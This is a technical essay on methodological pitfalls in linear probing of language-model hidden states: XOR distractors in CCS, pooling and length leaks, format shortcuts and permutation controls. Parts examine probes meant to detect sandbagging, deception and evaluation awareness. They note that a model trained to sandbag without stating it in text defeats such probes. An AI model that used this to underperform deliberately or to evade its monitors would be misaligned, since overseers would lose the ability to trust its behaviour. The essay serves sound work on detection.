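| Positive | Banana | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| Negative | Banana | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Positive | Shed | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Negative | Shed | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 1 |

The probe in the last column outputs 1 for one member of each pair and 0 for the other, so its loss is zero. The average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is 1 for a "Banana" pair and 0 for a "Shed" pair. The method has therefore learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" without being given that label.

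The XOR matters because a probe that reads d directly would do badly. Such a probe gives both halves of a pair the same output, so its loss is 2 on each "Banana" pair and 1 on each "Shed" pair, compared with 0.25 for always answering 0.5. Centring has not fully removed w, since a nonlinear probe could recover it by multiplying d by w × d.

Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that, for any yes-or-no property of the questions, a probe has the lowest possible loss if it outputs 1 and 0 for the pairs with the property and 0 and 1 for the others. The theorem does not guarantee that a linear probe can compute those outputs. That depends on whether the network's states contain the product.

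### Why a network might encode the XOR

If the state h depends only on w and d, we can always write it as

h = m + w·a + d·b + (w × d)·c,

where m, a, b and c are fixed vectors. The last vector is

c = ¼[h(+,+) − h(+,−) − h(−,+) + h(−,−)],

with the signs of w and d in brackets. It is zero only if "Banana" and "Shed" change the state in exactly the same way after "positive" as after "negative". A network with nonlinear layers is unlikely to achieve this exactly. As long as c is not a combination of a and b, a linear probe can read the XOR from noise-free states. With real states, c also has to be large enough to stand out from everything else that varies.

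The experiments in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* suggest that a linear probe can often read the XOR of two features. They used statements about cities, some containing "not", with "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. After the statements with and without "not" were centred separately, a linear probe could no longer read the presence of "not" well, but it could still read the XOR of "not" with the name.

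A commenter on the post suggested that the XOR may be a side effect of interference, where the network computes one feature slightly differently when another is present. Another commenter tried a different model and reported, with low confidence, more than 90% accuracy on the separate features but at most 75% on the XOR. A probe can reach 75% even if the network doesn't encode the XOR, by computing "A or B", which matches the XOR in three of the four cases. So how strongly the XOR is encoded may vary considerably between models and features.

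### What the probes found in practice

The unsupervised methods that Farquhar and colleagues tried classified sentiment well on ordinary film-review prompts. When they added "Banana" and "Shed" to the prompts for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. PCA and k-means clustering, which sorts data into a chosen number of groups, distinguished the two added words with high accuracy. CCS gave mixed results across 50 random starts, but a substantial number of its probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

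Real datasets rarely contain such an artificial marker, so the next experiment used an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert and gave her view of the review, randomly chosen as "positive" or "negative". The probes predicted Alice's view instead of the sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove the probes had found a representation of Alice's beliefs. The probes may only have detected whether her word matched the label word at the end of the prompt, which is another XOR. An instruction-tuned model, T5-FLAN-XXL, gave a similarly clear result only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

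In a third experiment, the prompt contained examples in which Alice identified the topics of texts, always wrongly when the topic was a company and correctly otherwise. It never stated an opinion about the text in question. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would give, while PCA and k-means mostly gave the right one. This result may not be general. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, could not reproduce it on three other models, where CCS remained accurate.

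A simple version of the PCA method shows why the probes choose one direction over another with the same ideal loss. It subtracts the centred x⁻ state from the centred x⁺ state for each pair, finds the direction along which these differences vary most, and splits the pairs by the sign of their difference along it. Suppose truth has a coordinate of +1 or −1 and the XOR of truth with "Banana" has a coordinate of +1.5 or −1.5. Their differences within pairs are ±2 and ±3, with variances of 4 and 9, so the method picks the XOR direction.

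CCS seems to follow a similar rule. Farquhar and colleagues found that it agreed with PCA more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. In the results of Burns and colleagues, PCA reached 70.1% accuracy and CCS 71.2%. These comparisons suggest that most of CCS's accuracy comes from the contrast pairs and their centring, and that the consistency loss adds little.

### Truth is an XOR too

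As a commenter on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* points out, truth is itself an XOR in this setup, so adding another normalisation step to remove the XOR terms would remove truth too. If s is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, the completed prompt is true exactly when the label word matches the review, which means w × s = +1. The table above also describes this case if "Banana" is replaced by "positive review" and "Shed" by "negative review".

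CCS can therefore find truth only because centring leaves products with w in place. A step that removed all of these products would also remove truth. Any improved method has to keep w × s and remove w × d, but the consistency of the pairs does not distinguish the two. A supervised probe can separate them using labels, provided that the distractor and the correct answer vary independently in its training data.

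### Normalising within clusters

Cluster normalisation, the method that Laurito and colleagues propose, tries to remove the distractors without labels:

1. Average the two states of each contrast pair.
2. Group these averages with a clustering algorithm.
3. Within each cluster, centre and scale the x⁺ states with their own mean and standard deviation, and the x⁻ states with theirs.
4. Train CCS or the PCA method on the normalised states.

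If one cluster contains only "Banana" pairs, d is always +1 there, so w × d equals w. It is then constant within each half of the cluster, so centring removes it. The truth signal remains as long as the cluster contains both positive and negative reviews.

Averaging the pair is meant to stop the clustering from using truth. One half of each pair is true and the other false, so truth cancels in the average, as do w and w × d. But the sentiment of the review, s, is the same in both halves, so it does not cancel. If the clusters separate positive reviews from negative ones, w × s is constant within each half of a cluster, so centring erases truth. If one cluster were 90% positive and the other 90% negative, the average difference between true and false prompts would again shrink to 36%.

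In the experiment with random words, the method nevertheless worked fairly well on Mistral-7B:

| Method | Accuracy on sentiment, centring over the whole dataset | Accuracy on sentiment, normalising by cluster |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| PCA on differences | 0.51 | 0.81 |

Logistic regression with labels reached 0.94. Laurito and colleagues used cluster normalisation only for training and normalised the test set as a whole, so the improvement comes from the probes learning better directions, not from giving test examples information about their cluster. But the added words form unusually clean clusters, and a subtler distractor might not form any.

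Laurito and colleagues say that their method does not distinguish what a model knows from what it simulates for a character. For example, if a model represents the beliefs of a typical expert, those beliefs are also consistent across negation and may vary from question to question, as truth does.

### Making consistency relative

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) examines what each of the two terms of the CCS loss contributes. Schouten and Bloem trained probes on Llama-2-7b, using 30 random starts. On statements about cities, the full loss gave an accuracy of 99%, the confidence term alone gave 98%, and the consistency term alone gave 70%.

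Burns and colleagues included the confidence term to rule out probes that always answer 0.5. Schouten and Bloem tried to rule them out without it by fixing the length of the weight vector and removing directions in which the training data do not vary. Accuracy with the consistency term alone stayed at 67%, so the confidence term must do something besides rule out these probes.

Their explanation is that a direction with little variance gives every state a probability close to 0.5. The two probabilities in each pair then add up to about 1 whatever the direction encodes. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions with more variance, where consistency is less likely to occur by chance. But it also favours the most prominent feature, even if another is more consistent.

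They propose measuring consistency relative to variance. Along a good direction, the sum of a pair's two centred states should be small compared with the states themselves. For example, coordinates of +0.01 and −0.01 should count as at least as consistent as +10 and −10, while +0.01 and +0.01 should count as inconsistent, however small they are. This kind of objective leads to an eigenvalue problem, which a computer can solve directly without a random start. The eigenvalues indicate how consistently each direction changes sign between the two halves.

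This helps when truth is not the most prominent contrast. At the final full stop, the PCA method was 51% accurate on the city statements and 53% accurate on Amazon reviews, while both of Schouten and Bloem's versions reached 99% on the city statements and 93% on the reviews. On most datasets, their versions performed about as well as a typical CCS probe, so their main advantage over CCS is that they do not depend on a random start.

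Contrast pairs and difference vectors do not solve the problem of "Banana" and "Shed". In the idealised table, truth and w × d both change sign within every pair, so they tie on relative consistency, however prominent each one is. We can tell from the eigenvalues that there are two such directions, but not which one is truth. Schouten and Bloem found that the datasets on which CCS is unreliable fail to isolate a single contrastive feature.

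### Subtracting the false state from the true one

Many researchers find a direction more simply, by subtracting the state of each false statement from the state of its true partner and averaging the differences. This average equals the difference between the two class means. Choosing the order of subtraction requires the label of every pair, so the direction is supervised even if the researcher never trains a classifier.

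Like any supervised probe, such a direction can look perfect on its own training pairs even when the states are pure noise, so researchers need held-out pairs to test it. Even on held-out pairs, comparing the two statements in a pair is easier than judging one statement alone. Suppose that true statements average 2 units higher than false ones along the direction, the content shared by a pair varies with a standard deviation of 3, and each statement has its own noise with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold then classifies 62% of single statements correctly. Subtracting one state in a pair from the other cancels the shared content, so the direction identifies the true statement in 92% of pairs.

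The higher score depends on knowing that exactly one statement in the pair is true. Anyone can create such a pair from a yes-or-no question by adding "yes" to one copy and "no" to the other. But somebody had to know where Tokyo is to be sure that exactly one of "Tokyo is in Japan" and "Tokyo is in Canada" was true.

### Random sign flips

Before running PCA on difference vectors, a researcher may multiply each one by +1 or −1 at random. This hides the order of subtraction, and therefore the label. PCA usually begins by subtracting the mean of its inputs, so the random signs also change what that step removes.

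Suppose each true-minus-false difference is 2t plus other variation, where t is the truth direction. The mean difference is then 2t, so centring removes the very component the researcher wanted to find. If the sign of each difference is randomised, about half contain +2t and half −2t, so their mean is close to zero. With 100 pairs, centring then removes on average only 1% of the variance due to truth, and PCA can find the truth direction if nothing else varies more.

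For contrast pairs, random signs can also bring back a feature that CCS is meant to remove. When every difference is "Yes" minus "No", each contains the same vector for the appended word, and centring removes it. Subtracting the mean of each half before taking differences has the same effect as subtracting the mean difference afterwards. After random flips, the word's vector has a positive sign in half of the differences and a negative sign in the rest, so it survives centring and may well be the largest component.

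| Order of subtraction | Does the order use the truth label? | What centring removes | What remains for PCA to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| True minus false | Yes | Truth | The appended word and other features |
| "Yes" minus "No" | No | The appended word | Truth and other XORs with the word |
| Random | No | Almost nothing | Truth, the appended word and other features |

The table assumes that half of the questions have the answer "Yes". If a researcher runs PCA without centring, the order of subtraction makes no difference, because PCA then depends only on products of coordinates within each difference vector, and these stay the same when every coordinate changes sign.

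PCA also doesn't determine the sign of the direction it finds. Someone has to decide which end means "true", and if they use labelled examples to do so, the procedure is no longer strictly unsupervised.

### When subtraction makes the comparison

Subtraction can also produce an answer that neither state contains. Suppose a network processes the numbers 61 and 74 in separate runs and encodes each as a multiple of the same vector v. The states are 61v and 74v, and their difference is −13v. A linear probe can use the sign of this difference to identify the second number as larger. If the states had no noise, the probe would be right for every pair of numbers.

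The network has represented two sizes but not which is larger, because neither run included both numbers. The comparison took place in the preprocessing. The second state is a side input that gives the probe information about the target beyond what the first state provides.

A score above 50% from one state alone would not show that the network compared the numbers either. If both numbers come independently from the range 1 to 100, a probe given only the first can be right about 75% of the time by guessing that it is larger whenever it is above 50.

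Joining the two states into one long vector instead of subtracting them has the same effect, since a linear probe can give the first state the weights v and the second the weights −v. A better experiment is to put both numbers into one prompt and probe a single state that comes after them. Even then, the state might hold the two numbers along different directions, and the probe could do the subtraction itself.

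The same problem can affect claims about preferences or plausibility. If each state encodes how likely one answer is, the difference between two states will predict which answer the model favours, even though the network may never have processed the two answers together.

### What else differs between two sets of prompts

A difference vector contains everything that differs systematically between the two sets of inputs. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much this matters for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers usually look for evaluation awareness by taking the model's average state on prompts that announce a test and subtracting its average state on prompts that resemble ordinary use. They then measure how well the resulting direction separates a different set of test and non-test prompts.

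Noël wrote six versions of each kind of framing, paired them in all 36 ways, and placed identical task text inside each. Directions computed from the same pair of framings on different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a similarity of only 0.37. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between the score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the wording. A researcher who tried only one pair could therefore have concluded either that awareness rises with model size or that it falls.

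To see what score a direction without the intended meaning would get, Noël used 204 contrast pairs that another researcher had released. Each pair contained the same question with a different answer letter. Noël computed

d(s) = (1/204) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two states in pair i and each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. This keeps the pairs, the model and the scoring unchanged but scrambles which half counts as a test. The score was the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at any layer. That rule rewards a direction that points the wrong way as much as one that points the right way, and it picks the best of many layers.

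Across four models and two prompt formats, the average score with random signs was 70% to 116% of the published score. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, while random signs gave 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other. No model exceeded its random-sign average by two standard deviations under both formats, though one did under the first and two others did under the second. Noël concludes that these scores are weak evidence of evaluation awareness, not that the models lack it.

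However, randomizing the signs can still leave a meaningful direction. If all the differences were the same vector, flipping their signs would change only the length and perhaps the sign of their average. This AUROC score ignores both, so the random version would score the same as the original, even if the direction were genuine. In the released pairs, a single difference had a similarity of only 0.14 to the full average, so random signs should remove most of the shared direction. In Noël's own prompts, where the task text is identical, the similarity was 0.99, so flipping signs within pairs would usually leave almost the same direction.

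Random directions score high partly because of the prompts used for scoring. The test prompts were mostly artificial multiple-choice questions about the model, while the others were real requests from users. A classifier given only which words each prompt contained separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with an average of 0.515 when the labels were shuffled. Words such as "choice" indicated a test, and words such as "write" indicated ordinary use. A direction that responds to the format of a prompt can therefore score well without representing evaluation. Unlike the published directions, the classifier was trained on the labels, so its score does not mean that it detects tests better than they do.

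## Can the choice of tokens put the answer into the probe input?

Yes, because the tokens a researcher chooses determine which text a probe can access, and that text may contain the label. If the researcher averages over several tokens, the average can also reveal how many there were, and the probe can use that count to predict any label that correlates with length.

### What a probe can see from each token

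In language models such as Llama, attention lets each token's state draw on the states of all earlier tokens but no later ones.

Suppose a researcher wants a probe for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing worse than one could. The researcher adds "Answer this question incorrectly" to the system prompt (the text before the user's message) for half of the questions. The label is then equivalent to whether that sentence is present. The model's activations at every later token can contain information about the sentence, so the probe can score perfectly by detecting the instruction, whether or not the model represents an intention to deceive.

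| Tokens the probe receives | What their states can depend on | How the label can get in |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | The whole prompt, but nothing in the reply | An instruction to lie or to fail |
| Answer token | The prompt, any reasoning before the answer, and the answer itself | Reasoning that announces the behaviour, or an answer that is the label |
| Average over the reply | The prompt and the whole reply | A verdict anywhere in the reply, or the reply's length |
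| Average over all tokens | The prompt and the whole reply | The instruction's own tokens, or the total length |

### Dropping a token does not undo its influence

Researchers sometimes run the model on the full text, then exclude the tokens that state the label when they average the activations. But the activations at later tokens may already contain information about the label.

Dropping the verdict token may not keep the verdict out of the probe's input, because attention can copy it to other tokens. Suppose the state of a single verdict token differs between the two classes by 20 units along some direction, and every token has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over 100 tokens shrinks the difference to 0.2 and the noise to 0.1, so a threshold classifies 84% of examples correctly. Now suppose attention has also copied the verdict faintly to the other 99 tokens,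 so that each differs by 1 unit between the classes. If the researcher drops the verdict token, the averages still differ by 1 unit, about ten times the noise, and the probe is almost never wrong.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues found such copies at punctuation marks (*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, 2023). They gave the model Pythia-2.8b short stories containing phrases such as "John hates parties," and measured its preference for ending the story with "excited" or "nervous". They then replaced some of the information that attention uses with information from a run in which the feelings were reversed. Replacing it at the phrases but not at their commas reduced the preference for the correct ending by 38%, and replacing it only at the two commas reduced it by 37%. The full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases before them when the story continued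 immediately, and 1.15 times when 22 irrelevant tokens came in between. A probe that receives only punctuation could therefore still be used to recover the sentiment.

In a model that reads from left to right, the researcher can avoid this by keeping only the tokens before the label first appears. If the label is in the system prompt, nothing useful remains, and the researcher has to run the model again without the instruction, which may also remove the behaviour. In a model such as BERT, which reads in both directions, the activations at tokens before the verdict can also encode it.

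### Filtering out the textual evidence

Boxo, Neelappa and Raval (2026), in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, measured how much probes for unwanted behaviour depend on such text. They studied three settings: sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. When they filtered out tokens that gave the behaviour away, such as system prompts and chain-of-thought reasoning (the steps a model writes before its answer), AUROC fell by between 8 and 38 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the setting. They note that this filtering is already standard when researchers evaluate monitors that read a model's output.

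If a filter only drops states after the model has read everything, the remaining states may still carry information from the filtered text, and the fall in AUROC then understates how much the probe relies on that text. Boxo and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by training models to show a behaviour without putting it into words, so there was nothing to filter. For bias, AUROC was 0.58 on these models, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation. For sandbagging, it was 0.51, compared with 0.89.

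A score of 0.51 is practically chance, so the probe would be no use against a model that sandbags silently in this way. The missing text may not explain the whole difference, because training a model to sandbag also changes its hidden states, and a probe fitted to another model's states could fail for that reason alone.

### Averaging the whole response or only its last four tokens

An experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from September 2026 shows how strongly a result can depend on pooling. The experimenter trained probes on 287 role-playing replies, some honest and some deceptive, and tested them on 912 multiple-choice replies, some of which were sandbagging. The experimenter tested each multiple-choice reply in its original form and again after replacing it with "After considering the question, my answer is" followed by the same selected answer.

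| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original reply | AUROC, fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same rewriting raised the score under one pooling rule and lowered it under the other. The two changes differed by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448), or by 0.395 after the experimenter corrected an error in how the training replies had been split.

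The two rows do not isolate the effect of the test tokens, because the experimenter fitted a separate probe for each pooling rule. The rows therefore differ in both the fitted probe and its test input. Besides changing the format, the fixed sentence removed the reasoning on which the sandbagging labels were based, made the replies nearly equal in length and moved the answer to the end. A score based only on which dataset a question came from reached an AUROC of 0.946, so the test labels were highly predictable without hidden states. It is unknown whether the probes used this cue.

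No pooling rule is best on every dataset. EleutherAI, a research group, found that averaging over tokens beat using the last token on one collection of classification datasets but did worse on another. It also trained attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. Researchers can inspect these weights to see which words a probe relies on. On a dataset of short biographies, for example, a probe attended to words related to gender.

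### How an average reveals its own length

Averaging can add information even if no token says anything about the label. Suppose that a reply has n tokens and that their states are pure noise, with 4,096 independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1. Each coordinate of the average then has variance 1/n. The squared length of the average is the sum of 4,096 squared coordinates, so it has

mean = 4,096/n and standard deviation = √(2 × 4,096)/n ≈ 90.5/n.

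For 50 tokens, the squared length is about 82, give or take 1.8. For 100 tokens, it is about 41, give or take 0.9. A threshold at 55 separates the two almost perfectly, and even replies of 50 and 60 tokens are easy to tell apart. If 90% of the lies in a dataset have 50 tokens and 90% of the honest replies have 100, a probe that can measure vector length will classify 90% of these noise vectors correctly.

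The average is a fixed function of all the token states, so it does not violate the data-processing inequality. But the number of tokens does not have to be present in any single state, and a researcher who concludes that the network encodes the label would be crediting it with a token count that came from the pooling step.

In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016), Adi, Kermany and colleagues discovered this effect by accident. They averaged the word vectors of Wikipedia sentences and trained a classifier to sort the averages into eight bands of sentence length. Accuracy was 45% to 65%, depending on the number of dimensions, compared with 20% for always choosing the most common band. Long sentences might contain different words, so the researchers replaced every word with a random one from the dictionary, and accuracy fell only slightly. The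 averaged vectors got shorter as the sentences got longer, as the calculation predicts. *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) reports a similar figure, 66.6% against a baseline of 20%, for averages of a different set of word vectors.

The effect should be weaker in a language model's hidden states, because the states of tokens in the same text are correlated. If all tokens in a reply share half of each coordinate's variance, the squared length of the averaged vector has a mean of 2,089 for 50 tokens and 2,068 for 100, with a standard deviation of about 46. The best threshold then classifies only 59% of replies correctly.

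### When a linear probe can read the length

In the noise example, the average vector has an expected value of zero for any number of tokens, so a linear probe cannot use its norm. (The classifier in *What you can cram into a single vector* was a small nonlinear network.) With real states, a linear probe can get the token count in at least three ways.

One way to leak the number of states, n, is to add the states instead of averaging them. If all the states share a common component, the sum contains n copies of it, and a linear probe can measure their total size.

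Another option is to scale the average to unit norm, but this can expose length, as it does for single states. Suppose that every state has a mean of 0.1 in each coordinate, so the shared component has norm 6.4. The average has a norm of about 11.1 over 50 tokens and about 9.1 over 100 tokens. After scaling, the shared component is 0.58 for 50 tokens and 0.71 for 100. The noise in that component is about 0.01, so a linear probe can easily separate the two cases.

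The first token can have an even larger effect. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes single coordinates as large as about 2,000, which is 10,000 times the median size of about 0.2. *House of Cards* (2024) found that the special start-of-text token always has such activations when it comes first. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the state that contains them stays nearly the same across inputs. A coordinate that equals 2,000 in the first token and is small everywhere else averages 40 over 50 tokens and 20 over 100. That difference is hundreds of times larger than the noise from the other tokens, so a linear probe could predict the token count from this one coordinate.

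Leaving the start token out of the average prevents this, but leaving it out of the model's input may not. *House of Cards* found that the massive activations in Mistral-7B move to the first full stop if there is no start token. An average over part of the text would then contain a huge state only if that part includes the first full stop.

A duplicate start token can also change the result. This happens when the chat template inserts one and the tokenizer then adds another. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports that the duplicate made a probe on a Mistral model look useless, with an AUROC of 0.534. Fixing this changed both the chosen layer and the score. The paper does not interpret the new score because it has no estimate of chance performance for that model.

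### Padding and position

Models usually process texts in batches, and software adds padding tokens to the shorter texts until all have the same length. If the researcher includes the padding when averaging token states, a linear probe can recover the amount of padding. For example, in a batch padded to 100 tokens, half of the average for a 50-token text comes from padding. If every padding token has the same state, with norm 64 (typical of 4,096 coordinates with unit variance), the averages for texts of 50 and 100 tokens differ by 32 units along that state's direction, while the noise is at most 0.1.

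Setting the padding states to zero removes this difference but can introduce another. If the researcher divides by 100 for every text, the average of independent noise has a squared length of 20 for a 50-token text and 41 for a 100-token text, which reverses the usual pattern of longer texts having shorter averages. The correct denominator is the number of real tokens. Using it brings back the original length leak, but the average then doesn't depend on the other texts in the batch. If the batches follow the order of a file that lists all true statements first, the amount of padding could identify the class.

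Padding can also affect a probe that uses one token. If texts are padded on the right and the code takes the final position in the batch, the probe gets a padding token for every text except the longest ones.

Even the correct last token can reveal the text's length, because its position is that length. Models usually receive position as an explicit input, but Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, showed that a probe can read position even without it. They fed random vectors to an untrained model with no position input. A small nonlinear probe could still estimate a token's position in the sequence, and it did better with more layers.

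This happens for the same arithmetic reason as with pooling. In an untrained model, attention gives roughly equal weight to all tokens so far, so its output at position m is an average of m vectors, with variance proportional to 1/m. The lowest layer of a trained model showed a very similar pattern. The network itself does this averaging, so the position information is part of the hidden state rather than a leak from preprocessing. But a probe for truth or deception could still use it as a shortcut.

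### How much of a probe's score comes from length?

How much the choice of tokens reveals the answer varies a great deal. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicts whether a model's program will pass its tests before the model has written any of it. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657, while a probe on the hidden states reached 0.881. The probe still reached 0.842 after a linear regression removed prompt length from every dimension, so most of its advantage over prompt length comes from other information.

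Length mattered more in *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which probes whether a claim about research methods is plausible or specious. The specious claims were systematically shorter. When transferred from one subject area to others, a probe had an average AUROC of 0.92, which fell to 0.79 when the researchers removed the direction that best predicted length. A probe given only length reached 0.81, but it was tested within subject areas, so the 0.81 is not directly comparable with the 0.79.

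*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) counts hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" to predict whether the model Qwen3-8B has solved a mathematics problem. The count had an AUROC of 0.807, but regressing out the length of the output lowered it to 0.474, slightly below chance. The count is a text feature, not a probe, but a probe that seems to detect uncertainty could rely on length in the same way.

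All these corrections are linear, so they can fail to remove a nonlinear relation to length. Because harder problems need longer solutions, regressing out length can also remove some of what the probe has correctly detected about difficulty.

### When length is the finding

Length can also be the probe's intended target. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, asked whether hidden states encode how long a model's reply will be. They trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token. The probe could not simply count tokens, because its input was not averaged over tokens and the model had not yet started its reply.

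On Llama-3.1-8B and a set of school mathematics problems, the probe's average error was 42.3 tokens, compared with 58.7 for always predicting the median length. A regression on the prompt's length and words had an error of 50.5. The wording of the question therefore accounts for about half of the probe's improvement over the median, and the hidden state contains information that this regression could not extract.

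A second probe estimated the number of remaining tokens at every point in the reply. It could use position as a shortcut, because a token further into the reply usually has fewer tokens after it. Merzouk and colleagues therefore compared it with a countdown that started from the first probe's estimate and subtracted one at each token. The countdown was off by 44.0 tokens on average, compared with 36.6 for the second probe. Across all models and datasets, the second probe beat the countdown by more than one token in 13 of 20 cases.

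The estimate also rose by an average of 73 tokens at 55 places where Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait" and seemed to change course, compared with a fall of 0.7 at similar positions elsewhere. The experiment does not rule out that the probe learned to associate the word "Wait" with longer replies. Adding the probe's direction to one layer of Llama-3.1-8B changed the average reply from 227 tokens to between 155 and 283, depending on the sign and strength. Without a comparison to random directions, we cannot be sure that this direction was responsible. The experiment also does not show that the model uses the estimate when it writes normally, but it is good evidence that a single state contains information about the length of the reply.

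### Format cues that no choice of tokens removes

Sometimes the label is tied to the dataset's format, so every reasonable choice of tokens gives the probe the same shortcut. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, probed Qwen3-14B for three kinds of reasoning: deductive, inductive and abductive (finding the best explanation). Each kind had 250 questions, all from its own benchmark. A probe on the last input token reached 100% accuracy at layer 32. A probe for the name of the benchmark did too, because the two labels were identical.

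Accuracy was near chance in the early layers, as we would expect if every prompt ends with the same template token, whose state only gradually picks up information about the question. Using a neutral token therefore does not keep cues elsewhere in the prompt out of the probe's input.

Sahoo and colleagues then regressed the benchmark's identity, the number of answer options and the length of the response out of the hidden states. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%, and they concluded that the separation was entirely due to format. But the benchmark's identity is identical to the target, so regressing it out is class-wise centring, and accuracy would have collapsed even if the probe had detected real differences in reasoning. Puzzlingly, they also report an accuracy of 33.3% from the number of options alone, although one benchmark has two options and the others have four,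 which should be enough for 66.7%. The data do show that this design cannot separate reasoning from format. Separating them would require questions of all three kinds in the same format.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) built a dataset closer to this ideal. Probes for evaluation awareness usually learn to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary requests, which differ in purpose and format. Devbunova trained such a probe on the last token of prompts to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the requests 113, so she first selected requests that matched the questions in length.

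She then had another model rewrite ordinary requests as benchmark questions, and the probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluations. It classified almost none that way when the requests were rewritten in an academic tone without the benchmark format. Matching for length had therefore removed one shortcut, but the probe could still rely on the benchmark format, which was a stronger one.

Some of the rewritten prompts accidentally included an "Answer:" field that the other model had already filled in. The probe classified only 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluations with those answers present, but 94 to 95% after Devbunova removed them. The probe received only the last token, so the answers probably lowered the figure by changing the text just before it.

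When she trained a new probe on data in which both purposes appeared in both formats, it misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests. This is encouraging, but the probe could still have learned to recognise the sources of the prompts rather than their purpose. The informal "evaluation" prompts were opening lines from a set of dialogues, and the deployment prompts all came from one collection of user requests.

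Individual words can also be a shortcut. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing the most predictive words lowered the AUROC of probes for malicious requests from 1.0 to below 0.10. The probes relied on those words, but an AUROC below 0.10 is far from the 0.5 expected by chance, so the edited prompts still differed systematically, in the opposite direction.

### When it is legitimate for a probe to read the text

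One reply is that a detector can legitimately use the text a model writes. If a model writes "I will pretend not to know this" in its reasoning and then gives a wrong answer, a probe that responds to that sentence has correctly detected sandbagging. The probe also takes little extra compute, because it uses states that the model computes anyway.

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) makes a similar argument about length. Its detector adds up a score over the tokens of an answer, so longer answers can get more extreme scores. The paper uses the raw scores in its main results because the detector is not given information about which model writes longer answers, and the paper considers length a legitimate clue. Regressing out length changed the AUROC for single answers by at most 0.01 in every comparison but one, where it fell from 0.88 to 0.81.

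This is a good defence of a detector if the clue will still be there when people use the detector. A model's plans may well appear in its reasoning after deployment. But a researcher's instruction to sandbag in the system prompt will usually be absent, so a detector that depends on it will usually fail then. Length is an uncertain clue for the same reason. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, output length predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, but 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions.

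The defence does not work for the claim that a model has knowledge it doesn't reveal. If a probe detects a confession in the text, even a high score is not evidence of hidden knowledge. To support that claim, the researcher has to test the probe on text that doesn't reveal the answer. In the sandbagging experiment by Boxo and colleagues, AUROC fell to 0.51 on such text.

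## Which control experiments reveal a leak, and what does each one miss?

Shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole pipeline exposes any step that uses the labels, but not a probe that relies on length or wording. Researchers can detect those leaks with other controls, such as replacing the hidden states with noise or giving a classifier only the text. Every control misses some leaks, so researchers have to choose controls by looking at what each step takes as input.

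### Where to shuffle the labels

Label permutation estimates what score a pipeline gives when there is nothing to find. The researcher reassigns the labels at random, trains and scores the probe on the new labels, and repeats this many times. With balanced classes and no leak, accuracy and AUROC should average about 0.5. If the real score is T, the score in shuffled run b is T_b, and there are B runs, the p-value is

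p = (1 + number of runs with T_b ≥ T) / (1 + B).

With 999 runs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

Shuffling the labels can reveal a leak only if it happens before the step that leaks. Suppose a step computes the probe input z = g(h, s, y) from the hidden state h, some side information s and the label y. If the researcher shuffles the labels after this step, the new labels are unrelated to z, so the probe scores at chance however badly the step leaks. If the researcher shuffles them first, the step computes g(h, s, y′) and passes on the new label y′ just as it passed on the real one, so the probe can score above chance.

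Two mistakes from earlier sections illustrate this. In both, the hidden states of 200 statements are pure noise with 4,096 independent dimensions, and the probe trains on 160 of the statements. One pipeline subtracts class means estimated from a separate reference set of 100 statements per class. The other keeps the 20 dimensions that correlate most with the label across all 200 statements before splitting the data.

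| Labels | Accuracy after subtracting class means | Accuracy after selecting dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 99.9% | 81% |
| Shuffled just before the probe | 50% | 50% |
| Shuffled before the first step | 99.9% | 81% |

The late shuffle misses the leak in both pipelines. With the early shuffle, the pipelines score 99.9% and 81% on meaningless labels, so equally high scores on the real labels are not evidence of anything. The 81% is lower than the 90% in the earlier example because that example had only 100 statements, which made chance correlations larger.

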